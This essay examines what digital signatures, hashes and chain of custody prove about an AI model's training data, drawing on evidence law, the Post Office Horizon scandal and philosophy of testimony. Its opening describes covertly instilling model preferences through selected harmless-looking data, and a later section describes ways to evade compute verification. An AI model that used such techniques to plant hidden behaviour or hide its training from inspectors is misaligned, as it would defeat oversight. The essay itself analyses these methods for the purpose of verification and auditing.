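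A teacher may not be necessary. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) started with lists of truly random numbers and calculated which ones would push a model toward naming a chosen animal. They changed the model's stated favorite animal by leaving selected numbers out of the training calculation. Their note is preliminary, and the numbers that worked best differed from model to model. But the result means that the choice of data can carry information even when every item is harmless, and a list of the items used doesn't show how they were chosen.

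These studies didn't test X-ray models, and the firm in the example wouldn't need subliminal learning, since its artificial X-rays could openly resemble the clinic's. The hospital should therefore ask which model generated any synthetic data and demand a training record for that model too. It should pay particular attention when the generating model and the final one share a base. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Cloud's team found that the preference for owls passed only between models with the same base.

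### Counting the computing

A developer that claims to have used no more than a certain amount of computing is also claiming that it used no undeclared chips. Signed logs can show what each declared chip did, but they contain nothing about undeclared ones. Shavit's 2023 proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, which could apply within a country or between rival governments, addresses this gap. It relies on snapshots that chips save and transcripts that explain them, and it also requires governments to track AI chips through the supply chain so that nobody can secretly stockpile them and understate the total.

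Inspectors would then examine a random sample of each owner's chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the 1,000 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the 1,000 chips aren't on the inventory, the chance is zero, however many of the others they check.

Shavit compares the scheme to the inspections that let countries use nuclear power while others verify that they aren't making weapons. But he warns that governments may be unable to find all of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips that manufacturers had already sold, many without the necessary security features. Developers can also train on ordinary consumer processors, though less efficiently. Because of these unmonitored machines, inspectors can't reliably detect training runs below a certain size. The scheme doesn't cover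 small models or the fine-tuning of existing ones, so it probably wouldn't cover the X-ray firm's model.

Newer technical designs still need an inventory. In the zero-knowledge scheme of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, for example, somebody has to establish that the auditor's recording device is connected to all of the developer's machines.

Synthetic data also complicates the total. A developer could use most of its computing on a first model, use the rest to train a second model on the first one's output, and report only the second run. A limit on computing would have to cover both runs, so inspectors would also need to know which model produced the training data.

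## What courts take chain of custody to prove

Inspectors who count chips and auditors who compare hashes want to know whether an item is the one someone claims it is. Courts have long had to settle the same question about wills, weapons and suspected drugs, and they treat it separately from whether other claims about the item are true.

In law, attesting a document means vouching for its signing. In England, the Wills Act 1837 requires two witnesses to be present when a person signs a will or acknowledges the signature, and then to sign it themselves. They don't have to read the will, and they have still done their job correctly if it leaves someone a house that the person never owned.

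A notary's certificate is just as narrow. In an acknowledgment, the notary checks a person's identity and certifies that this person admitted to signing. In a jurat, the notary certifies that the signer also swore the contents were true, but the signer, not the notary, vouches for them. The digital signature on the X-ray firm's statement is roughly equivalent to an acknowledgment.

### What the chain connects

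Chain of custody is the documented sequence of people and places that held an item of evidence. For example, an officer seizes a bag of powder, seals and initials it, and locks it away. A courier takes it to a laboratory, where an analyst checks the seal and opens it. Each of them signs a log.

*Thoughts on Melendez-Diaz* (2008), a post on a legal blog, objects to treating this paperwork as a technicality. The chain is part of authentication, which means showing that an item is what the party offering it claims it is. Without authentication, nothing connects the item to the case. A U.S. Department of Justice brief describes a defendant who argued that the government hadn't shown that the laboratory tested the same drugs an undercover agent had bought from him.

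Chain of custody matters most for items that look alike, such as bags of white powder or many chest X-rays. A witness can recognize a pistol by its serial number. A hash can identify the X-ray firm's data in the same way and, like a seal, reveal changes, but only from the moment the firm computes it.

In a drug case, a complete chain of custody proves that the powder a laboratory tests is the powder police took from the car. It doesn't prove that the powder is cocaine or that the defendant knew it was in the car.

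### A low threshold, with gaps allowed

Federal Rule of Evidence 901 sets the standard of authentication in US federal courts, and it is low. The judge doesn't decide whether the item is genuine, only whether a reasonable jury could find that it probably is. A judge who privately doubts a photograph may still have to let the jury see it. For most other questions about admitting evidence, the judge must be personally persuaded:

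| Standard | What the judge must find |
|---|---|
| Authentication, Rule 901(a) | A reasonable jury could find the item more likely than not genuine |
| Most other preliminary facts, Rule 104(a) | The fact is more likely than not true |

Courts also tolerate gaps in the chain. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in a footnote to *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) that the prosecution must establish the chain but needn't call everyone who touched the evidence. The prosecution decides which steps are important enough to prove. Gaps normally affect how much weight the jury gives the evidence, not whether the jury may hear it.

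Cryptographic chains are much stricter than legal ones. In the *Training Witnesses* system for recording training runs, deleting one record breaks the chain and the check fails. A court can be more lenient because the jury will also hear who had the key to the evidence room and whether the seal looked disturbed. A verifier that only compares hashes has no such evidence to consider.

### Why a certificate doesn't replace the analyst

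*Melendez-Diaz* is better known for its main holding, which concerned laboratory certificates. In 2001, Boston police arrested Luis Melendez-Diaz and two other men, and later found 19 small bags of powder hidden in the police car that had carried them. At his trial for cocaine dealing, the prosecution offered the bags and three certificates that gave their weight and stated that they contained cocaine. The laboratory analysts had sworn to the certificates before a notary, but none of them testified at the trial. The jury convicted him.

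The Court held, five to four, that this violated Melendez-Diaz's Sixth Amendment right to confront the witnesses against him. The certificates were testimony because their purpose was to prove a fact at trial, so he was entitled to question the analysts who had made them. At trial he hadn't known which tests they had run, or whether interpreting the results took judgment they might have lacked. Notarization didn't help the prosecution, since it showed only that the analysts had sworn to the certificates.

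Massachusetts argued that neutral scientific tests needed no such questioning. The Court had once accepted similar arguments, admitting absent witnesses' statements if they seemed trustworthy enough, but it abandoned that approach in 2004. The Court also noted that the analysts had sworn their certificates six days after the tests. A trusted timestamp on the X-ray firm's label file would leave a similar gap, because it would date the file rather than when a radiologist looked at the image.

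The majority contrasted the analysts with court clerks, who had traditionally been allowed to certify that a copy matched an official record, but not to certify what the record showed. In the X-ray firm's case, a person who certifies that two hashes match is acting like the clerk, and one who certifies that the labels are right is acting like the analyst.

Two later cases closed off ways around the ruling. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the prosecution had offered a blood-alcohol report through an analyst who hadn't signed it or watched the test. New Mexico's highest court had allowed this, partly because it regarded the analyst who signed the report as a "mere scrivener" who had copied a number from a machine. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because the absent analyst had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal unbroken, that its number matched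 the report, and that he had followed the procedure, none of which appeared in the machine's output.

In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the analyst who had tested the drugs had left the laboratory. A colleague read her notes and report, then gave the jury what the state called his independent opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court held that her statements supported his opinion only if they were true, so the jury had in effect heard them as evidence of what they asserted. It left the Arizona courts to decide whether the statements counted as testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the body of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, reports that lower courts disagree about what the ruling forbids. Most seem to hold that an expert may not rely on an absent analyst's report at all, while others would forbid only disclosing it to the jury.

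Only defendants in criminal cases have the right to confront witnesses, so a hospital suing the X-ray firm couldn't invoke it, but the reasoning in *Smith* is still useful. If an auditor certifies the firm's labels after reading the firm's own records, the auditor is in the same position as the second analyst in *Smith*, and the auditor's opinion is little more reliable than those records.

### What a hash certificate leaves open

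Since December 2017, parties in US federal courts have been able to authenticate many digital records without calling a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process generates, such as a log of who entered a building. A qualified person certifies that the process produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. The qualified person typically certifies that the copy and the original have the same hash.

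The firm could use the second rule for its images and the first for its training log. The other side must receive notice and a chance to object, and the committee notes that accompany the two rules set out how much remains open to objection:

- A certificate can establish that a printout shows a real web page. The defendant can still deny having posted the words on it.
- A certificate can establish that a spreadsheet came from a particular computer. The other side can still object that its figures are unreliable.
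- A hash match can establish that a copy of a hard drive is exact. The accused can still deny having put the files there, and can still object to statements within them.

"Original" in Rule 902(14) means whatever the examiner copied. If somebody had altered the hard drive a week earlier, the hashes would match anyway.

### Statements inside statements

A statement in a certified file may also be hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as evidence that its content is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the speaker, but they allow many exceptions. Under Rule 805, when one hearsay statement repeats another, each needs its own ground for admission.

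*Johnson v. Lutz*, a New York case from 1930, shows how a chain of statements can fail as evidence. A police officer had written a report of a fatal traffic accident based on what bystanders told him. The officer had a professional duty to report accurately but the bystanders did not, so the court excluded the report, however carefully the officer had recorded their statements.

The X-ray firm's claim that image 4,017 shows pneumonia could rest on four statements, by three different speakers:

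| Statement | Who makes it | Possible ground for admitting it |
|---|---|---|
| "I've had a fever for three days" | Patient | Rule 803(4), statements made for medical diagnosis |
| "Findings consistent with pneumonia" | Radiologist | Rule 803(6), records of a regular activity, including diagnoses |
| Label 4,017: "pneumonia" | Firm | Rule 803(6), if the firm kept the list as a matter of routine and the other side shows no reason to distrust it |
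| "The labels are correct" | Firm | Probably none if the firm offers it; Rule 801(d)(2) if the hospital offers it against the firm |

Hashes and signatures can tie all four together so that nobody can change one later. They don't supply a ground for any of them.

The last row favors the hospital. If the labels turn out to be wrong and the hospital sues, it can put the company's sales statement before the jury, because under the rules the statement counts as an opposing party's. The company generally can't use its own sales statement to prove its case.

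### A matching hash and somebody's earlier look

US appeals courts have had to decide what police can learn from a hash match. Email and storage companies keep lists of hashes of known child sexual abuse images. When a customer's file matches one, the company's software sends a report to a national clearinghouse, which passes it to the police, often before anyone has opened the file. If an officer then opens the file without a warrant, the defendant may argue that this was an illegal search.

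The police may repeat a search that a private party has already made, as long as they don't go significantly beyond it. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), after employees of a delivery company opened a damaged package and found white powder. How the rule applies to files identified by hash depends on whether a hash match counts as a search of the file's contents, which is disputed.

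In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that a detective didn't need a warrant to open files that Microsoft's software had flagged by their hashes, because opening them merely confirmed what the match already suggested. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit reached the same conclusion about files that Google had flagged. A Google employee had looked at each listed image before the company stored its hash, so the match made it virtually certain that Miller's files showed what the employee had seen. Miller hadn't disputed that the matching was reliable.

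The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Nobody at Google had opened Luke Wilson's four files, and the report gave only a category for them. The agent opened the files, learned what the images showed, and used that information to obtain a warrant. A California state court had already upheld the same search in a separate prosecution of Wilson. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit also held that a match wasn't a substitute for looking at the file, but it let the conviction stand because the police had acted in good faith.

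| Case | Could the police open the file without a warrant? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Reddick* | Yes | Opening it only removed any remaining doubt |
| *Miller* | Yes | An employee had seen the matching image |
| *Wilson* | No | The agent learned more than the match had revealed |
| *Maher* | No, but the evidence stood | Nobody at the company had viewed this file |

None of the four courts rejected the mathematics. They disagreed about whether one person's look at the first file can stand in for a look at the second. These are rulings about privacy, so they don't settle how far a jury should trust a match, but they separate its two parts clearly:

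chance that the second file deserves the label ≈ chance that the files are identical × chance that the first label was right

With SHA-256, the first factor is practically 1. If the reviewer who looked at the first file gets two labels in 100 wrong, the result is about 98%, and a longer hash won't improve it. In *Reddick* the first factor was less simple, because Microsoft's PhotoDNA matches slightly altered copies as well as identical ones.

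The X-ray firm might likewise label a new image "pneumonia" because it matches one in an older hospital archive. The match would be excellent evidence that the images are the same, but the firm would be relying on the diagnosis of whoever read the archived image.

### When a machine makes the statement

Hearsay rules apply to statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man arrested near the Mexican border claimed he had been on the Mexican side. The prosecution used a Google Earth picture with a digital tack at the coordinates an agent had recorded. The Ninth Circuit held the tack wasn't hearsay because the program had placed it automatically. A tack placed and labeled by hand would have been hearsay. In *Miller*, the Sixth Circuit likewise held that the right to confront witnesses didn't apply to data that a computer system had entered in a report.

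The same distinction applies to the records in AIBoMGen, the platform that generates its own record of each training run. A hash that the platform computes wouldn't be hearsay, but a dataset name that the firm types in probably would be.

A party offering a machine's output must still authenticate it under Rule 901. One way, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to show that the process produces an accurate result. Critics object that the rule's wording confuses authentication with reliability. The essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 and considers what would happen if rulemakers abolished the provision. A memo for the advisory committee had warned that abolition might make simple machine output harder to authenticate.

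Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that courts had left a gap in the rules for testing machine statements. Cross-examination exists to expose when a human witness lies, speaks unclearly, misperceives or forgets. Machines have comparable faults. Their makers can design them to give false results, their output can be ambiguous, and their analysis can be unsound. Roth argues that when a jury's conclusion depends on believing what a program reports, the other side should be able to test the program's credibility.

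Her suggestions include access to the machine before trial, disclosure of its earlier outputs, rules for how people build and operate it, and instructions to the jury. She also argues that a machine can be a "witness" under the Sixth Amendment, in the sense that the accused should get a meaningful chance to discredit it. The court in *Miller* reached the opposite conclusion three years later, but her other proposals don't depend on that argument. They would also suit an attesting program. A verifier could give it test runs with known violations and check whether it records them.

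### The Post Office and the presumption of correct operation

The best-known warning about trusting computer records comes from England and Wales. From 1984, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required a party relying on a computer document to show that the computer "was operating properly", or that any fault hadn't affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing the section because most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by data entered incorrectly. Since the section was replaced by a presumption in 2000, courts have assumed that a computer worked correctly unless someone produces evidence that it may not have. If someone does, the party relying on the computer must prove that it worked correctly.

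Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran the branches responsible and prosecuted many of them. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) acknowledges that hundreds were wrongly convicted on false evidence produced by faults in Horizon. According to Computer Weekly, 555 former sub-postmasters took the Post Office to the High Court over the system's reliability. In 2019 the court found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

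A Horizon printout could therefore be an authentic record of what the system contained and still show a debt that didn't exist. The sub-postmasters could in theory rebut the presumption, but they needed error logs that Fujitsu and the Post Office held.

People disagree about how much the presumption was to blame for the convictions. In a press release, the Ministry of Justice blamed the convictions on "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". It added that no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court, although a change might help defendants to challenge computer evidence. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that the presumption was at fault because the sub-postmasters could not rebut it. The project wanted prosecutors and software developers to bear the burden of proving that a system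 is reliable.

These explanations fit together. Concealment does the most damage when the weaker party has to find the fault first, because it can't point to errors it hasn't seen. A hospital would have the same problem if it had to accept the X-ray firm's training record until it could prove a defect.

The ministry asked for views on reform in January 2025. It wanted the reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device "merely captured or recorded", such as digital photographs and breathalyzer readouts. The reform would then cover the model's finding of pneumonia but not the chest X-ray. The boundary is not always clear, because a breathalyzer calculates its reading, and the Nikon camera that signed an AI-generated picture of a pug had combined two exposures in software.

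The consultation closed on April 15, 2025. The government that ran it left office in 2026, and the ministry still promises on its page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". The presumption remains in place.

### Proposed Rule 707

The US Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to deal directly with AI output and close a gap left by Rule 702. When an expert witness relies on a program, Rule 702 already requires the expert's methods to be reliable. But a party could offer the program's output without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the program but doesn't know how it works.

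The May 2026 draft requires a party offering AI output to show that the output will help the jury, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. This normally requires an expert. In exceptional circumstances, other proof may be enough, such as convincing tests that show a low error rate. The draft's explanatory note states that a Rule 902(13) certificate isn't enough, because it covers authenticity and doesn't assure reliability.

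The note also suggests what a judge should look into, and most of it would serve the hospital as a list of questions for the X-ray firm:

- Do the training data represent the population in the case at hand?
- Has anybody validated the system under similar conditions?
- What records does the system keep or delete, and can others reproduce its output?
- Have evaluators independent of the developer tested it, and did they have proper access?
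- Has the other side received enough information about how and why it works?

A signed dataset and training record would contribute to the first and third answers. Even for those, a perfect list of 100,000 images wouldn't show whether the patients in them resemble the hospital's own patients.

Rule 707 isn't in force and may never be. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a first version in August 2025, and its *Meeting Agenda* (2026) counts more than 70 written comments. Some commenters thought the rule addressed a problem that didn't exist yet, but others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, thought the problem already existed in criminal cases. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule and planned to consult technology experts in the fall. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than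 three years.

A symposium scheduled for October 2026 will consider whether Rule 707 is necessary at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027* includes changes to Evidence Rules 104 and 902 but not 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

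### Whether questioning matters more than technical marks

The committee is also holding back a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings of things that never happened. Under the draft, a party who calls a recording a deepfake must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the recording must then persuade the judge that it is more likely authentic than not, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets. Testimony from a witness who recognizes the scene would ordinarily not be enough at that stage, because the witness "may well think that the item is genuine" even if it is fake.

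The committee sees no urgent need for the rule. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, reported that the committee was studying the results of an AI survey of nearly 1,000 judges by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. Only fifteen respondents had dealt with deepfake issues.

In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) consider future fakes that cost nothing to make and that no test can tell from genuine recordings. Proposals that rely on expert detection fail against such fakes because they assume every fake contains some flaw. The three scholars are still optimistic, because courts have always dealt with evidence that is easy to falsify. A witness can lie without leaving any physical trace, and people could stage or retouch photographs a century ago. Courts respond by examining the circumstances,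 such as who made the recording, who had a reason to fake it, and what other evidence there is.

Diamantis and colleagues therefore regard a strong adversarial process as the main safeguard. They expect jurors to become more skeptical of digital media and better at judging it, which they think could give people a better grasp of reality than they have now.

The argument is strong against relying on detection software to settle the matter. It is weaker against signatures, because they provide positive evidence of where a file came from and don't depend on finding a flaw in a fake. That evidence can be wrong, as the Nikon case showed, but it took a photographer deliberately probing the camera to discover this, an approach in keeping with *Deepest Fakes*.

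A more serious problem is that adversarial testing often doesn't happen. Most criminal convictions in the United States follow guilty pleas, so there is no trial at which to cross-examine witnesses. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government a fabricated recording convincing enough to produce an indictment. The government later had the case dismissed without giving a reason on the docket, and the fabrication came out in open court only at the informant's sentencing for obstructing justice. Nobody has established that AI made the recording. The public record doesn't suggest that a forensic examination exposed it, so the case offers little support for relying on either technical checks or the adversarial process.

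The Horizon prosecutions had courts, defense lawyers and a right to cross-examine, and innocent people still went to prison. Questioning works only if the questioner has evidence to draw on. A lawyer who wants to ask why a training log has no entries for Tuesday afternoon needs a log that nobody could have altered afterwards. Signed records are most useful here as evidence for questioning, and Diamantis and colleagues are right that the records can't replace it.

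### The X-ray firm in court and at the negotiating table

Suppose the hospital buys the model, finds that it misses many cases of pneumonia, and sues. The firm's single signed statement would come apart into six claims, and the firm would need different evidence for each:

| Claim | How the firm might get it before a jury | What the hospital could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| File | Certificate of matching hashes, Rule 902(14) | What happened to the images before the first hash |
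| Run | Certified training record, Rule 902(13) | Whether the recording program worked and the key was safe |
| Exclusivity | Engineers who ran the training | Files they left out or didn't know about |
| Label | Radiologists' reports, or the radiologists in person | Any of the diagnoses |
| Consent | Signed forms and someone who can authenticate them | What the patients understood and agreed to |
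| Performance | An expert with validation tests | Whether the test patients resemble the hospital's |

A hash provides most of the evidence only for the file claim. Claims further down the table depend increasingly on people who must explain what they did.

In a lawsuit, the hospital could make those people answer. A court can order the firm to hand over internal messages and error logs, compel a radiologist to testify under oath, and punish lies as perjury. Before the purchase, the hospital usually has no way to compel answers, so if it asks who labeled image 4,017, the firm can decline to say.

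Rule 901 can set a low threshold because it only admits an item into a process where someone will challenge it. A hospital that buys an AI model once it has checked that the signature is valid applies the same low threshold but skips the challenge that should follow.

A court must reach a decision on whatever evidence the parties bring, but the hospital, as a buyer, can walk away. It can use that freedom to bargain for some of a court's powers: a right to inspect the training records, a promise that the firm will pay if its claims prove false, and an hour with the radiologists who wrote the labels.

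## When a signed statement is a reason to believe it

A hospital that can't question the X-ray firm under oath still has to decide how far to believe its statement. People constantly make such decisions, because almost everything they know about history and medicine, and even their own date of birth, comes from other people. Philosophers call any statement offered as true "testimony", in or out of court, and they disagree about when it is reasonable to believe it. A signature adds something different under each of their views.

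### Reasons for trust, or trust by default

David Hume wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*). But he thought that hearers need grounds for relying on it. Philosophers who agree are called reductionists, because they reduce trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. They hold that a hearer must have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony.

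The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two versions of the view that a hearer needs reasons to believe a speaker. On the global version, the hearer needs reasons to think that people generally speak the truth. Such reasons are hard to collect, because confirming what Alice said may mean asking Bill, and confirming Bill's reliability may mean asking Carly. On the local version, which Elizabeth Fricker defends, the hearer needs grounds for trusting this speaker on this occasion. Critics reply that a traveler can reasonably believe a stranger's directions to a hotel while knowing almost nothing about the stranger.

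A signature gives a local reductionist a way to record who said what. The hospital can learn that the firm's statements are usually accurate only if it knows which statements the firm made. But a firm founded last month can produce a signature as valid as that of a firm with a 20-year record of accuracy. The hospital also usually relies on testimony to believe that the key belongs to the firm, because it trusts a certificate from an authority that another organization has put on a list.

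Thomas Reid, C.A.J. Coady and Tyler Burge reject the demand for positive reasons. Reid thought that people are naturally disposed both to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. Graham (2018), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, explains Burge's Acceptance Principle as the view that people are entitled to accept whatever someone presents to them as true, if they can understand it and have no stronger reason to reject it. Burge argues that this principle is justified independently of experience, but Graham raises three doubts about his argument.

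Opponents object that belief by default is gullible. Jennifer Lackey imagines aliens who drop a notebook with an entry, apparently in English, about hungry tigers eating some of their friends. A reader has no particular reason to doubt the entry, but believing it would be irrational. A valid signature from an unknown alien key would not make believing it any more rational.

On the default view, the statement would have deserved belief even without a signature, which mostly removes one reason for doubt. A successful check rules out tampering in transit, and a failed one gives the hospital a reason to reject the statement. But the firm also wants to make a sale, and no check of the signature removes that reason for doubt. In practice, then, both camps would tell the hospital to look for evidence about the firm.

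*Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998) attributes to Burge the view that the mental processes behind memory and conversation can preserve beliefs without justifying them. In a long proof, for example, memory carries the result of step three to step forty but does nothing to prove step three. An integrity check is similar, since a hash can help preserve the label on image 4,017 but doesn't show that the label is correct.

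Even preserving the words perfectly may not be enough. The philosopher Joey Pollock disputes the common assumption that a hearer who learns from testimony receives exactly the content the speaker meant. A radiologist may write "pneumonia" to mean that the image is consistent with pneumonia, and a buyer may read the same word as a confirmed diagnosis, which the radiologist never claimed.

### Signing as taking responsibility

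Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) argues that a speaker who explicitly tells somebody something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives the hearer a different kind of reason to believe it than evidence does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a fingerprint in an ice cream shop. The print is evidence that someone was there even if they left it unintentionally, whereas an assurance has to be given intentionally.

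Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, develops a similar view. On his definition, a speaker tells a hearer that *p* if the speaker intends to give the hearer a right to believe *p* simply through the hearer's recognizing that intention, and the hearer does recognize it. The right can lapse if there is evidence against *p*. If a woman tells a man that it's noon and he refuses to treat this as any reason to believe it, he slights her. But if he has seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post, he can doubt the time without slighting her. Similarly, a hospital can verify the firm's signature without, in effect, doubting the firm, but asking to have the labels re-read does express doubt about the firm.

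The speaker also takes on responsibility for justifying the statement. If somebody challenges the hearer, the hearer can ask the speaker for a reason, and a speaker who has none has culpably misled the hearer. A signature makes it hard for the firm to deny that it accepted this responsibility, but the hospital must still establish which claim the firm is responsible for. By signing a label file, the firm might mean "this is our file" or "these labels are right". A notary's acknowledgment and a sworn statement differ in the same way. The hospital should therefore ask the firm to sign a written statement that the labels are right.

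Some assertions don't carry this burden. In *Problems of Sincerity*, Moran (2005) describes a student who outlines the causes of the American Civil War as the lectures presented them, without believing the account. The student makes assertions, but student and teacher both understand that the student isn't informing the teacher about the war. An employee who ticks "labels reviewed" because the form won't submit otherwise may be doing something similar. The resulting record could have a valid signature even though nobody had told the hospital anything in Moran's sense.

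The main objection to the assurance view is that an eavesdropper seems to have as much reason to believe a statement as the person it was addressed to. Suppose a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. If she knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging testimony, it is hard to see why receiving the assurance should make your belief better justified than hers. Likewise, a second hospital that finds the firm's signed statement online has the same grounds for believing it as the hospital that received it, although only the recipient has a right to complain.

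*Understanding that We're Getting Told* proposes a compromise in which listeners use evidence to interpret telling, although telling is not itself a way of giving evidence. A signature is well suited to this role because it is evidence of who gave the assurance and in what words.

### Whether a chain can create knowledge

The firm's labels may have passed through many hands before reaching the hospital. Many philosophers think that such a chain can only pass knowledge along. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, divide this view into two principles:

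- **Sufficiency:** if the speaker knows that *p* and the hearer believes the speaker, then normally the hearer comes to know that *p*.
- **Necessity:** if the speaker doesn't know that *p*, the hearer can't come to know it by believing the speaker.

They compare the second principle to relying on someone to pay your bar tab who is as broke as you are.

Lackey attacks both principles. She argues against sufficiency with the example of Jill, who truthfully tells Phil that she saw an orca. Jill is reliable about whales, but she wants to promote a whale-watching business and would have reported an orca even if she hadn't seen one. Lackey concludes that Phil doesn't gain knowledge from her report. The X-ray firm could be in Jill's position. It may know that its labels are right, but if it would have signed the same statement regardless to win the contract, the hospital learns little from it, and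 the signature would be valid whether or not the labels were right.

Lackey's best-known case against the claim that a speaker must know something for others to learn it from them is a schoolteacher called Stella. Stella is a creationist who accepts that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her. She considers it her duty to teach what the evidence supports, so she consults reliable sources, prepares careful notes and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, so she doesn't know it, but her pupils seem to learn it from her. Lackey concludes that the reliability of the statement matters, not the speaker's belief. Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words*, a review of her book, describes Stella as an unreliable believer whose statements are reliable.

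Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, set out the main replies:

- Paul Faulkner answers that Stella passes on what *others* know. The principle needs only a small repair, which is that somebody earlier in the chain must have the knowledge.
- Robert Audi poses a dilemma. If the pupils rely on Stella alone, they don't know, because she would teach whatever the school required. If they also know that the school teaches only truths, they do know, but not purely from testimony.
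- Sebastian Kletzl argues that Stella is really saying "according to the experts, humans evolved from *Homo erectus*", which she does know.

To get around these replies, Carter and Nickel imagine a chain in which nobody who passes on the result believes it. Three physicists share a religious belief that the existence of a certain particle would refute. One of them observes the particle and submits a paper, the other two repeat the experiment and confirm the result, and Stella, who is also religious, teaches it once it is published. Her students apparently come to know it. Burge replies to cases of this type that the people in the chain had the knowledge collectively. Carter and Nickel worry that this reply is dogmatic without an independent reason to think that the knowledge must have been there already.

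The physicists' case strongly challenges the rule that some individual must already know, but it is much weaker evidence that passing a message along creates knowledge, because everyone in the case contributed something. The physicists ran experiments, and Stella chose and understood a paper that had passed review.

Suppose that label 4,017 passes from the radiologist to the hospital through ten intermediaries, including archives, a data broker and the firm. Each only checks the previous signature and adds its own. On the transmission view, the hospital can know that the patient had pneumonia only if someone in the chain knew it, and only the radiologist could have. Lackey's view supports a similar conclusion. Each intermediary would also have forwarded a wrong diagnosis, so the statement is no more reliable at the end of the chain than at the beginning.

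Carter and Nickel's term for what the ten hands are passing on is hearsay. In another of their examples, a man with laryngitis has his eight-year-old son, Ian, phone an internet provider and repeat its instructions, which Ian doesn't understand. A defender of the transmission view can call this hearsay rather than testimony, because Ian acts more like a voice message machine than a witness. A relay that also examines the X-ray does more than Ian. If the seventh hand is a second radiologist who re-reads the image, the label becomes more reliable because of that reading, not because of the seventh signature.

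### What a check is worth

A simple calculation gives the same result in numbers. Suppose that 90% of the firm's statements are true. On the way to the hospital, somebody alters 5% of all its statements, and only 20% of the altered ones are true. A hospital that doesn't check the signature should have this much confidence in a statement:

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 20% = 86.5%

If the signature passes, and nobody has stolen the key, the statement is one of the unaltered 95%. It then deserves 90% confidence, so the check has added 3.5 percentage points. With *a* for the share altered, *r* for the share of the firm's original statements that are true, and *t* for the share of altered ones that are true, the general rule is:

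gain from checking = *a* × (*r* − *t*)

The confidence after a successful check is *r*. A longer hash or a second public log can't raise it. Making up the remaining ten percentage points requires more accurate statements or evidence from another source.

The gain is much larger over ten unsigned handovers. If each handover alters 5% of the statements that reach it intact, only about 60% of all statements arrive unaltered.

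| Firm's statements that are true | Unchecked, one handover | Unchecked, ten handovers | Verified, any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 44% | 60% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 62% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% | 67% | 99% |

A signature lets readers detect whether a statement was changed after signing. This helps a careful firm most, because its statements are more likely to be accurate when it signs them. It does very little for a careless firm's customers, because the statement may already have been wrong.

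The calculation assumes that true and false statements are equally likely to be altered. If 90 of 100 statements are true and a saboteur alters five of the true ones, 85 of the 95 untouched statements are true, and a valid signature justifies 89.5% confidence. If the saboteur alters five false ones instead, 90 of the 95 are true, and a valid signature justifies 94.7% confidence, which is higher than the firm's own 90% reliability.

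Something like the second case could happen if some of the images came from a badly run clinic that both misdiagnosed patients and mishandled files. A successful check would then be weak evidence that an image had come from a better clinic. The added confidence would come from information about the source, which the hospital could get more directly by asking which clinic supplied the image.

### How signing might make the firm more honest

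The calculation also treats the firm's 90% as fixed, but signing may change it, which is the best argument for attestation. A signature with a trusted timestamp establishes who said what and when. A hospital that discovers a lie can then trace it to the firm and seek a penalty, so a firm that expects this may lie less. J. L. Austin, whom Hinchman sets out to defend, made a similar point about ordinary speech when he compared saying "I know" to making a promise: "if I say it lightly, I may be responsible for getting you into trouble."

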